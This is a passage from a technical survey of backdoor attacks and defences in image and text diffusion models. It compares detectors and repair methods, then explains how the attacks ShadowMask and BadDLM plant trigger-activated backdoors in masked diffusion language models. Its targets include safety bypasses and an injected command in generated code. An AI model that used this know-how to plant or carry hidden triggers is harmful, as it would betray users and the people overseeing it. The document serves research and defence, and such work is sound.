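The extended version, Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, adds a second stage that is almost the same as TERD's comparison of two noises. The researchers tested it on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. Some had the attacks' default triggers, such as a grey box or small stop sign, and others had patterns that are harder to recover, such as a large stop sign or warning signs. Each cell shows the share of backdoored models detected,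 followed by the share of clean models wrongly flagged:

| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadDiffusion, default | 89% / 53% | 96% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25% / 50% | 12% / 0% | 93% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, default | 43% / 13% | 93% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16% / 17% | 65% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 12% / 40% | 89% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
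| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8% / 32% | 6% / 14% | 76% / 4% |

TERD's perfect record did not extend to the difficult triggers, and Elijah's false alarms make it hard to use even where it finds most backdoors. Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers themselves, however, so PureDiffusion might perform worse on triggers that another group chose.

PureDiffusion flags a model if either the recovered trigger or the pictures it produces look suspicious, and each check catches models that the other misses. When a backdoor had three different targets, comparing pictures caught 52% of the models and examining the trigger caught 97%. For triggers that resemble Gaussian noise, comparing pictures caught 97% and examining the trigger caught 24%. Together the checks caught at least 97% in both cases. Recovering a trigger takes about 40 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

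All three methods assume the trigger is one fixed pattern added to the starting noise. They also need the model's weights, because the search uses gradients. Truong and Le describe a variant for defenders without the weights, but it still involves planting a backdoor in a copy of the model.

### Attention maps that look alike

None of this helps with prompt triggers, which leave the starting noise untouched. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the denoiser's cross-attention instead. Each word in a prompt has an attention map that shows which parts of the picture it influences. In an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" differs from the map for "beach". In prompts with a Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion trigger, every word's map has nearly the same shape as the trigger's. This makes sense for a backdoor that replaces the whole picture, since the other words no longer correspond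 to separate things in it.

The simpler of T2IShield's two tests averages each map over 50 denoising steps and measures how far the maps M_i of the L tokens lie from their mean M̄:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

A prompt with F below 2.5 counts as triggered. The other test classifies prompts using the covariance between the maps, which captures their similarity in more detail than F does. Its classifier was trained on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 ordinary prompts.

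Wang and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged prompts that really contained a trigger. Since half of their test prompts were ordinary, the rate of false alarms follows approximately:

| Backdoor | Test | Triggered prompts detected | Ordinary prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rickrolling | Distance from mean | 98% | about 8% |
| Rickrolling | Covariance | 86% | about 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Distance from mean | 96% | about 49% |
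| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 95% | about 23% |

Triggered prompts are much rarer in real use. If one prompt in a thousand contained a VillanDiffusion trigger, the covariance test would raise more than 200 false alarms for each correct one.

The tests take about 10 milliseconds, but they need the attention maps from a complete generation. They also assume that the trigger dominates the prompt. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* found no such effect with Textual Inversion, where the trigger only names a particular object. A follow-up by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examines how attention changes during generation, which they consider a better indicator than a fixed snapshot.

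### How much does each word change?

NaviT2I, a 2025 method from Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, doesn't require the trigger to dominate. It replaces one word at a time with padding, skipping common words such as "the", and runs the denoiser for a single step. For each word k it calculates

V_k = (change in the denoiser's activations) / (change in the prompt's embedding)

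Removing an important word from an ordinary prompt changes both the activations and the embedding, so V_k divides the first change by the second. Removing a trigger changes the activations by more than its effect on the embedding would suggest. The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter.

One step is enough because the prompt has most of its influence early on. Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered and an ordinary prompt partway through a 50-step generation. The finished picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

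They compared NaviT2I with T2IShield's covariance test and with UFID, which generates four pictures from altered versions of the prompt and checks how similar the pictures are. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Backdoor | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
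| Rickrolling, whole picture | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, attribute | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I patch, invisible character | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I patch, sentence | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Personalisation, "* car" | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

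The older methods work well mainly when the backdoor replaces the whole picture. NaviT2I is also faster. It takes 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID on the same graphics card.

False alarms are still a problem for NaviT2I. It flags any prompt that scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts, so if clean prompts' scores are normally distributed, it flags about 12% of them. A higher threshold would miss more triggers. At the current threshold, NaviT2I classified 89% of prompts correctly on average and 72% for EvilEdit.

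The method needs access to the model's internals and a small set of clean prompts. It assumes that removing a single word noticeably weakens the trigger, which may be why a whole-sentence trigger was harder to detect than an invisible character. It also runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where T2IShield doesn't work because the denoiser is a transformer. On that model, it scored 99.9% against Rickrolling's whole-picture backdoor and 82.8% against the attribute version.

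### Detection without the weights

An outside auditor may not be allowed to see a company's model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose that the company hand over only the noise predictions from each generation. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

TNC_t = mean squared difference between the predictions at steps t and t − 1

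This number is stable for ordinary prompts, but a trigger can make it jump at the steps where the backdoor changes how the image would normally develop. The auditor calculates the mean and standard deviation for each step from logs the company supplies for 500 clean prompts. The detector flags a prompt if the value at any step in its checking window exceeds that step's mean by a set number of standard deviations, between 2.5 and 6 depending on how much the step normally varies.

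Across five backdoors, TNC-Detect classified an average of 86% of prompts correctly, compared with 75% for NaviT2I. Both did well against VillanDiffusion, at 96% and 94% respectively. Against a DreamBooth backdoor, TNC-Detect reached 75%, while NaviT2I reached 53%, close to guessing, probably because this backdoor mainly disturbs the middle and later steps and NaviT2I checks only the first. EvilEdit was again difficult to detect, and TNC-Detect classified 74% of prompts correctly.

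The method assumes a sudden change in the noise predictions but nothing about the wording of the trigger. It also depends on the company to supply genuine logs from clean prompts.

### Changing every prompt

A defender can disrupt a trigger without detecting it by slightly altering every prompt before it reaches the text encoder. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* tested this in 2024 with a program that replaces foreign look-alike letters with Latin ones, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and adds or deletes a few characters. If the trigger is "beautiful car", the program might change it to "beautful car", which still produces a car but no longer matches the trigger.

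| Backdoor and trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rickrolling, two look-alike characters | 100% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" and "[V]" | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |

This defense needs no access to the model, and it raises no false alarms because the program alters every prompt. However, it also changes what honest users asked for. FID improved from 29–42 to 23–31, but it doesn't measure whether the pictures match the original prompt.

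Replacing words with synonyms can only work as a defence if the trigger depends on exact wording. SemBD uses a described situation as its trigger, and paraphrases also activate the backdoor, so this defence would probably not work against it.

### Attacks built with detectors in mind

Chen and colleagues designed SemBD partly because fixed trigger words and single-object targets are vulnerable to defences that try out possible triggers or check whether attention maps look alike. Removing a word might still expose SemBD. The backdoor usually fails to activate when a sentence is missing one element, so NaviT2I's procedure would often switch it off, but the activations might not change enough to raise an alarm. Neither the eight backdoors in the NaviT2I comparison nor the five in the TNC-Detect comparison included SemBD.

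They did not include BadBlocks either, an attack that retrains only selected blocks of the denoiser. Wu and colleagues present it as a challenge to defences based on visual inspection or feature analysis. A defender with the weights can also use STEDF, the detector in *STEDiff*, which looks for the traces backdoor training leaves in particular weights and for uneven behaviour across the denoising steps. *STEDiff* reports a detection rate of up to 99.8%.

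In principle, BadBlocks could be a good target for such a test because it concentrates its changes in so few weights. But 99.8% is a best case, and harmless fine-tuning changes weights too, so the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary fine-tuned models is at least as important.

### Removing the backdoor

A defender who does not know the trigger can still train the model further on clean data. This training corrects only the mistakes that the model makes on clean prompts, and a backdoored model makes few, so its response to the trigger changes only as a side effect. In the tests of encoder backdoors with LoRA adapters, that effect was large only when the adapters taught the model to draw the trigger's own subject. These adapters were not designed as a defence, so longer training of the whole model might do more.

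A defender who knows the trigger can retrain the model to stop responding to it. After recovering a noise trigger, Elijah retrains the model to cancel the shift that the trigger causes. For triggers in prompts, *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) uses the backdoored model as its own teacher, training it to respond to a prompt containing the trigger as it would to the same prompt without it.

T2IShield finds the trigger word before removing the backdoor. It splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half whose picture resembles the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one token is left. The search takes about 39 seconds and assumes that the trigger is a single token that produces the target on its own. An editing method called Refact then changes the text encoder so that this token acts like an empty prompt. For triggers that T2IShield had located,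 Refact cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1%. Another method, UCE, edits the cross-attention layers instead. It reduced the rate to 20%, but the resulting pictures looked little like the clean model's.

Erasing the trigger is a poor remedy when it has a meaning of its own. If EvilEdit has made a model generate a zebra for "beautiful dog", mapping the phrase to an empty prompt stops the zebras but does not make the model generate dogs for that phrase again.

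*Backdoor Sentinel* includes a repair method, TNC-Detox, that doesn't need to locate the trigger. It starts with one prompt flagged by the detector. A language model makes 100 variants of the prompt by adding details around the original text, so any trigger stays in place. The backdoored model and a separate reference model each generate images from these variants. TNC-Detox then trains the backdoored model with two losses. The first trains it to denoise the reference images correctly when given the triggered prompt. The second pushes apart its noise predictions for the reference images and the backdoored images, to disrupt generation of the backdoor's target. Training lasts 50 rounds and covers only the part of the generation process where the detector found anomalies.

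| Backdoor | Success before repair | Refact | UCE | TNC-Detox | FID on clean prompts, before → after TNC-Detox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 |

Refact worked only on the single-character trigger. UCE removed three of the backdoors but badly degraded images from clean prompts, raising their average FID from 42.9 to 90.2. TNC-Detox left the average almost unchanged at 42.4, but quality fell on three of the four models. The fourth improved. DreamBooth had badly damaged it, and training on images from a sound model probably repaired some of the damage.

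Restricting the repair to the suspicious steps mainly reduces the training needed. When Wang and colleagues spread 50 training rounds over all the steps, the sentence backdoor still succeeded 42% of the time. With 200 rounds, that fell to 0.3%, but FID on clean prompts rose to 50.6.

TNC-Detox needs the model's weights, a triggered prompt that the detector has already flagged, and a reference model that generates the right image for that prompt. Wang and colleagues have in mind a company that has fine-tuned the downloaded model on private data and doesn't want to lose that work. A defender with no such work to preserve could use a trustworthy reference model instead of repairing the backdoored one.

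## Why do these methods not transfer directly to discrete text diffusion?

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of placeholders and fills them in over several steps, often many at once, which can be very fast. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola et al., 2026) reports that the commercial model Mercury produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on standard graphics cards. Anyone can download the weights of other diffusion language models, including LLaDA and Google's Gemma Diffusion, so their users face the same risk from doctored checkpoints as users of Stable Diffusion.

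*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) and *BadDLM* (Zhai, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) both state that backdoor attacks on image diffusion models do not directly apply to discrete text diffusion models, because the image attacks depend on continuous noise. Neither paper compares its attack with an adapted image attack, so the claim is based on how the models work.

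### How masked text diffusion works

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe a method that now underlies most open models of this kind. Its forward process keeps each token with probability α_t and otherwise replaces it with a special mask token. For a token x and the mask m, the result z_t is a random draw with these probabilities:

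z_t ~ Cat(α_t · x + (1 − α_t) · m)

"Cat" stands for a categorical distribution, which gives a probability for each option in a list. α_t falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1, so it corresponds to ᾱ_t in the image formulas. Once a token is masked, it stays masked, and the terminal distribution puts all its probability on the fully masked sequence.

In the sentence "Dogs sleep all day", with one token per word, each word has a 50% chance of staying visible at α_t = 0.5. One possible result is "Dogs ■ all ■", where ■ is the mask. The denoiser, a transformer that reads the whole sequence at once, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at each mask. If it gives the correct words "sleep" and "day" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the cross-entropy loss, which counts only the masked words, is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.8 = 1.83.

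Training also multiplies this sum by a weight. If α_t = 1 − t, the weight is 1/t, which makes up for the smaller number of masks when t is low. In the example the weight is 2, and the loss becomes 3.67. The full loss is the average over random sentences, values of t and mask patterns:

L = −E [(1/t) · Σ log p_θ(x_i | z_t)], summed over the masked positions i

Generation starts from four masks, "■ ■ ■ ■". In a step from time t to an earlier time s, the sampler replaces each mask with probability (α_s − α_t)/(1 − α_t), drawing the new word from the denoiser's predicted distribution. With four equal steps, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which reveals one word per step on average. The sequence might become "■ ■ all ■", then "Dogs ■ all ■", and each new word helps the denoiser predict the rest. In practice, most models reveal the most confident predictions first instead of choosing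 positions at random.

### Half a trigger is not a token

Truong and colleagues write the forward processes of BadDiffusion and TrojDiff as a sum of the target, a trigger term and a noise term. This works because any mixture of pixel values is another pixel value, as when half white and half black make grey.

A word cannot be mixed with a trigger by adding a fraction of each. A model can represent "dog" as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for "dog". Adding half of that list to half of the trigger's list gives a list with two entries of 0.5, which does not represent any token. Averaging the tokens' ID numbers does not work either, because the average of 2,000 and 4,000 is 3,000, which is the ID of an unrelated word.

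The masked formula mixes the probabilities of a word and a mask, so at α_t = 0.5 the result is either "dog" or a mask, each half the time, and never something in between. An attacker can control how often a trigger word appears but not its strength, which rules out the faint patterns used in invisible image attacks. However, a text trigger doesn't need many small shifts to stand out, since a single word in a row of masks is unmistakable.

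*Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Hersche, Moor-Smith et al., 2025) describes a variant that gives the denoiser blended tokens, which mix the mask with the model's best guesses from the previous step. But the model makes these blends itself, and anyone who types a prompt can still supply only whole tokens.

### The starting point contains no noise

BadDiffusion shifts the mean of the starting noise. A masked text model has no such noise to shift, because it starts from the same row of masks every time. Its outputs differ only because the sampler later makes random choices. An attacker can change the start only by replacing a mask with a visible token, which a defender could spot without a statistical test such as DisDet's.

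*Latent Shadows* (2026) proves that a suitably matched Gaussian process can produce the same forward process as masked diffusion. An attacker still lacks the noise they need, because an ordinary masked model receives only tokens and masks, not the underlying Gaussian values. Shifting those values could affect only which words turn into masks and when, and at the start of generation every position is a mask anyway.

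### The sampler has no trigger to subtract

BadDiffusion trains the network to predict the noise plus part of the trigger, so that the sampler subtracts both. In masked diffusion, the network outputs probabilities for words and the sampler draws from them, so there is no subtraction to exploit.

The change from predicting noise to predicting data only partly explains why these methods do not transfer directly. Even when an image denoiser is trained to predict the clean picture, BadDiffusion still needs a correction, because a noisy pixel mixes the target with the trigger. In the earlier one-pixel example, the network would have to predict 0.75 instead of the target's true value of 1. A text position never holds such a mixture, so when the trigger is present, the correct output is the target word. This makes the attacker's training goal simpler than BadDiffusion's.

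### Visible words stay where they are

In an image model, the eyeglasses trigger fades from the noise as the target image, a cat, appears. Masked diffusion has no such transition because the denoiser, as Sahoo and colleagues define it, copies every visible token unchanged. If generation starts from "sudo ■ ■ ■", the finished text will begin with "sudo". Training cannot change this because visible tokens do not contribute to the loss.

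The trigger can still affect the other three words because the denoiser uses it as context, and it then works like a prompt trigger. Cao and colleagues do this in their tests on the smaller of their two models, where they put the trigger word in the input half of the sequence and hold it fixed while the model fills in the other positions.

Some newer samplers weaken this obstacle by turning a few finished words back into masks so that the model can correct mistakes. Remasking could remove a trigger from the answer. The denoiser would then fill the gap with whatever fits the surrounding words, which may not be the attacker's target.

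### The prompt has no encoder of its own

Like Rickrolling, *Trigger without Trace* (2025) alters CLIP's text encoder, using a particular sentence structure as the trigger. LLaDA, the text diffusion model introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), has no separate encoder to alter. A single transformer processes the prompt and the partly masked response as one sequence.

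EvilEdit's one-second edit is difficult to apply to LLaDA for the same reason it is difficult to apply to Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. LLaDA's key and value matrices process the prompt and the response together, and each token's vector changes from layer to layer.

An attacker could still edit the table that gives each token its first vector. Copying the row for "cat" into the row for "dog" would make the model treat "dog" as "cat". This is a much weaker attack than Rickrolling, which can replace the meaning of a whole prompt.

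This obstacle may not last. Kuleshov and colleagues report that Gemma Diffusion and the newer Nemotron models use an encoder to process the existing text and a lighter decoder to fill in the new tokens. An attacker could try to retrain that encoder so that a prompt with the trigger produces the same vectors as another prompt.

### Poisoned examples still work

VillanDiffusion's caption attack starts from ordinary noise and uses the ordinary loss, so none of these obstacles affects its basic idea. To attack a text diffusion model, the attacker pairs prompts that contain the trigger with chosen responses, and the model learns the connection through normal training.

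Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, three months before the two attack papers. They poisoned masked diffusion models that answer questions about images, using training images that contained a trigger and were paired with responses the attacker chose. The attacker could change the data but not the loss, and the backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time.

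In Cao and colleagues' main tests of training masked models from scratch, data poisoning succeeded more than 60% of the time whenever at least 0.5% of the examples carried the backdoor. Their claim that poisoning is ineffective against these models is therefore too strong. Poisoning did mostly fail at a rate of 0.1%, and both May papers found it weaker than attacks designed for masked diffusion.

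Zhai and colleagues attribute the weakness to random masking, which dilutes the training signal. Suppose the attacker wants the response to open with a certain four-word phrase. A left-to-right model must predict the first word from the prompt alone every time it trains on the example, so the trigger always matters. A masked model often receives some of the four words as input and can predict the others from them without using the trigger.

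If the masking rate t is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance that all k words of the phrase are masks at the same time is

∫₀¹ tᵏ dt = 1/(k + 1)

Training masks all four words at once only one time in five, yet generation always starts from that state. The chance is lower still in LLaDA's pretraining, where masks can also cover the trigger. The probability of a visible trigger with all k words masked is then 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), or one in 30 for four words.

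By this calculation, longer phrases should be harder to plant. Very short phrases should also be hard to plant, because a single word makes up only a tiny share of the positions the model trains on. Both effects fit Cao and colleagues' tests of four target lengths, in which plain poisoning did worst with the shortest target and second worst with the longest.

### Text diffusion without masks

The obstacles change when a model corrupts text in a different way. Gemma Diffusion is a uniform-state model, whose forward process replaces words with random words from the vocabulary. Continuous models, such as *LangFlow* (2026), turn each word into a vector, add Gaussian noise, and convert the denoised vectors back into words.

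| | Masked | Uniform-state | Continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation starts from | Masks only | Random words | Gaussian noise |
| Can an attacker shift the starting distribution? | Not without adding visible tokens | Yes, by making some words more common | Yes, as with images |
| Can the trigger turn into the target? | Not if the sampler keeps visible words | Yes | Yes |

In a uniform-state model, the trigger has to be distinguishable from words that appear by chance. Gemma Diffusion generates blocks of 256 tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a given word would appear in about one random block in 120, so a one-word trigger would sometimes appear by accident. The same word would appear at least twice in only about one block in 28,000. Cao and colleagues leave corruption processes other than masking to future work, and Zhai and colleagues tested only masked models.

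Continuous models are the most similar to image generators. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a small change to a word's vector does not correspond to a clear change in the text, and that converting vectors back into words adds errors. These problems affect text quality, but they would not stop a noise trigger, which doesn't need to mean anything as text.

The mathematics makes the attack easier on continuous diffusion language models. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Davis, Roos and colleagues, 2026) describes models that mix noise and text along a straight line, as rectified-flow image models do with noise and pictures. As with those image models, the ordinary sampler should carry triggered noise to the target without BadDiffusion's correction. The network predicts the text instead of the direction of the line, but the sampler calculates the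 direction from that prediction, so the attacker only has to train the network to predict the target.

No one appears to have published a test of a noise trigger on a continuous text model, so this remains a prediction. It could soon matter in practice, since Davis and colleagues report that these models have begun to rival discrete ones. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, SemiCat, beat discrete diffusion on four of six likelihood tests. SemiCat also reveals some words outright during generation, so it would probably present some of the same obstacles as masked models.

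### What carries over

Chou and colleagues linked a second starting distribution to the attacker's target, and this general idea does not require Gaussian noise.

*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that generate molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds. Atom and bond types are categories, like words. The clean forward process gradually replaces them with random types, drawn, for example, according to their frequencies in the training data. For graphs with the trigger, the attacker chooses different frequencies and keeps a small group of atoms and bonds fixed throughout. The trained model then generates backdoored molecules when it starts from the attacker's distribution. The attacker must control the random start, but the attack shows that discrete data alone does not prevent this kind of backdoor.

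The forward process for text leaves room for the same idea. Sahoo and colleagues first write it in a more general form:

z_t ~ Cat(α_t · x + (1 − α_t) · π)

Here π is the distribution of tokens that replace the original words. Ordinary masked diffusion puts all of π's probability on the mask token, but an attacker who controls training can choose a different π for the poisoned examples. ShadowMask, Cao and colleagues' attack, gives some of that probability to the trigger. BadDLM keeps the all-mask endpoint and instead changes how often the target words turn into masks during noising.

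## How have backdoors been rebuilt for masked text diffusion?

Two attacks from May 2026, ShadowMask and BadDLM, change how training corrupts the poisoned examples, which plants a stronger backdoor than training on such examples in the usual way. In the published tests of both attacks, the trigger is in the prompt and the answer starts as an ordinary row of masks. A defence called UNMASK followed later that year.

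### ShadowMask: words that turn into the trigger

ShadowMask takes its main idea from VillanDiffusion, which links a second starting distribution to the attacker's target. Clean examples go through the ordinary forward process, where every corrupted token becomes a mask. In a poisoned example, Cao and colleagues let a corrupted token become either the trigger g, with probability ρ, or the mask m:

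z_t ~ Cat(α_t · x + (1 − α_t) · [ρ · g + (1 − ρ) · m])

Suppose α_t = 0.4 and ρ = 0.25. A token stays unchanged with probability 0.4, becomes the trigger with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and becomes a mask with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. At the last step, no original tokens remain, and on average a quarter of the positions hold the trigger.

The reverse process has to undo both kinds of corruption, masks and triggers. For example, in a step from α_t = 0.4 back to α_s = 0.6, a position that holds a mask becomes the target word with probability (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3, as in ordinary masked diffusion. It stays a mask with probability 0.61 and becomes the trigger with probability 0.06. A position that holds the trigger also has a 1/3 chance of becoming the target word. An ordinary denoiser would leave the trigger unchanged because the trigger is a visible word.

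With the schedule α_t = 1 − t, the loss on a poisoned example is

L = −E [(1/t) · Σ log p_θ(x_i | z_t)], summed over positions i that hold a mask or the trigger

The loss for poisoned examples differs from the clean loss in two ways. The corrupted text z_t comes from the new forward process, and the sum includes the positions that hold the trigger. Clean examples keep the ordinary loss.

### How one word in a prompt sets it off

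These formulas seem to start generation from a mixture of triggers and masks, which a user's software would never produce. The tests are more realistic, and in them ShadowMask works as a prompt trigger. On the smaller model (139 million parameters), one trigger word stays fixed at a random position in the input half, and everything else except the separator between the halves starts as masks. On the larger model, LLaDA-8B, the trigger is part of the user's question, which stays visible throughout.

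The appendix also shows that the small models were trained with ρ = 1, so every corrupted token in a poisoned example became the trigger and none became a mask. At generation time, the input contains one trigger and hundreds of masks. The backdoor works despite this mismatch, but the results provide little evidence about mixtures of triggers and masks, which take up most of the derivation.

Setting ρ to 1 may help because ordinary masking can hide the trigger as well as the target. For a four-word target, the calculation in the previous section gives a one in 30 chance that a round of training leaves the trigger visible and hides all four target words. Corruption that writes more copies of the trigger can't hide it, so the chance rises to one in five. For a target of k words, the chance improves by a factor of k + 2. This advantage should disappear on LLaDA, because fine-tuning there never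 masks the prompt.

### How much better than plain poisoning?

Cao and colleagues trained the small model on Wikipedia articles or web pages. They used the trigger words "scooted" and "smirked", with a prompt-injection sentence and a file-deleting command as the targets. An output counted as a success only if it began with the exact target. They either trained from scratch or fine-tuned about 45% of a clean model's parameters. The table gives the range of success rates over the four combinations of dataset and trigger:

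| Poison rate | From scratch: ShadowMask | From scratch: plain poisoning | Fine-tuned: ShadowMask | Fine-tuned: plain poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 79–100% | 0–9% | 34–90% | 0–1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 63–93% | 88–98% | 0–37% |
| 1% | 93–100% | 72–93% | 90–100% | 2–84% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 86–98% | 91–98% | 41–91% |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, ShadowMask reached the nearly 100% success the paper claims on three of the four models trained from scratch, and 79% on the fourth. Its advantage is largest at low poison rates and in fine-tuning. However, ShadowMask requires control of the training code, and an attacker with that control can usually raise the poison rate instead. A low poison rate would be most useful to an outsider who can only add data and therefore can't use ShadowMask.

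Target length affected ShadowMask less than it affected plain poisoning. At a poison rate of 1%, ShadowMask planted a one-token target with success rates of 100% and 88% for the two triggers, compared with 2% and 0% for plain poisoning. With a 36-token target, ShadowMask succeeded every time, while plain poisoning succeeded 53% and 24% of the time. Using fewer generation steps didn't weaken the backdoor in one model, which produced the target every time with anything from 32 to 1,024 steps.

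Cao and colleagues measured utility by using another language model, GPT-2 Large, to compute the text's perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable. On the Wikipedia data, the clean model scored 11.74, and the models with 0.1% poisoning scored 12.17 and 12.74. On web pages, perplexity rose from about 11.2 to 12.4. Some of the increase may come from shorter training rather than the backdoor, because the clean models trained for 100,000 and 200,000 steps and the backdoored ones for only 75,000.

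On LLaDA-8B, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning with small adapters. A language model graded the answers to 256 clean questions and passed 82.03% of them, compared with 85.31% after clean fine-tuning. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance. The test has no plain-poisoning baseline, so it doesn't show that LLaDA needs the new forward process.

### BadDLM: hiding the target words more often

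BadDLM keeps the ordinary mask and changes only how often it covers certain words. Zhai and colleagues designed the attack for instruction fine-tuning, where the prompt stays visible and only the response is masked. The trigger is therefore always visible, and the remaining weakness of random masking is that the model can infer masked target words from visible ones.

The attacker first marks the target-relevant positions in each poisoned response. If the backdoor promotes a brand, for example, these are the positions of the brand's name. Suppose a round of training masks ordinary words at a rate ρ, which has nothing to do with ShadowMask's ρ. BadDLM masks the marked words at a higher rate ρ_λ, given by

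logit(ρ_λ) = logit(ρ) + λ, where logit(ρ) = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

Adding λ to the logit multiplies the odds by e^λ. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the odds rise from 1 to 7.39, so the masking rate becomes 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. Clean examples have no marked positions, so their masking doesn't change.

Zhai and colleagues started instead by keeping ordinary masking and giving the loss more weight when the masks covered more of the marked words. They multiplied the loss by a factor of e^λ for each marked word under a mask, and scaled the weights to average 1. They then proved that both methods have the same expected loss.

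For example, with one marked word, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 2, half of the training rounds mask the word and get a weight of 7.39/4.19 = 1.76. The other half leave it visible and get a weight of 1/4.19 = 0.24. The masked rounds therefore contribute 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88 of the total weight, so the average is the same as if the word were masked 88% of the time and all rounds had equal weight. Because each word is masked independently, the weights for several words multiply, and the same argument applies to each word separately.

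In practice, changing the masking rate is better than weighting examples, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate a batch and make training erratic.

Most of the experiments use λ = 1.8. If ρ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this raises the chance that all four words of a target phrase are masked at once from 20% to about 51%. The model is therefore trained much more often on the state in which generation begins.

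### What BadDLM could plant

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and another open diffusion model, Dream-7B, on 4,000 examples, of which 10% carried the backdoor. The trigger was the word "sudo". The four targets were mentions of Nike in shopping advice, a hostile tone, an unwanted command inserted into generated code, and answers that ignore the model's safety training. They compared BadDLM with plain fine-tuning on poisoned data and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. These are the success rates:

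| Target | LLaDA: plain | LLaDA: DPO | LLaDA: BadDLM | Dream: plain | Dream: DPO | Dream: BadDLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brand | 38.5% | 72.8% | 91.2% | 45.1% | 69.6% | 94.1% |
| Tone | 42.4% | 69.8% | 94.5% | 48.9% | 67.5% | 93.2% |
| Safety bypass | 48.4% | 65.2% | 91.8% | 52.4% | 63.8% | 91.3% |
| Code | 52.4% | 76.4% | 94.8% | 53.8% | 70.9% | 90.5% |

BadDLM lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 0.2 percentage points, while DPO lowered it by about one point. The clean models rarely produced the targets. Even the brand, which a clean model might well recommend, appeared in only 2.7% of LLaDA's answers and 5.8% of Dream's.

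The plain baseline may not be an exact control. At λ = 0, BadDLM is identical to plain fine-tuning on the same data, so its results at a small λ should be close to the baseline. At λ = 0.5 on LLaDA, the brand and tone backdoors fit this, with success rates of 40.4% and 40.8%. But the code backdoor reached 76.9%, compared with 52.4% for the baseline, and the safety backdoor reached only 28.4%, compared with 48.4%. For those two targets, the baseline probably differed from BadDLM in more than the masking.

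The comparison between values of λ is cleaner. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.8 increased the brand backdoor's success from 40.4% to 91.2% and the safety backdoor's from 28.4% to 91.8%. At λ = 4, the safety backdoor's success fell back to 69.5%, and MMLU accuracy with the code backdoor dropped from 65.3% to 62.8%. At that setting, the model rarely trains on partly filled-in targets, which it has to handle in the later steps of generation.

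The attack works with triggers other than the word "sudo". A three-word nonsense phrase worked about as well, and a trigger made of several words scattered through the prompt succeeded 86% to 91% of the time. Training all of the model's weights instead of adapters also gave success rates above 90%.

### Defences borrowed from other language models

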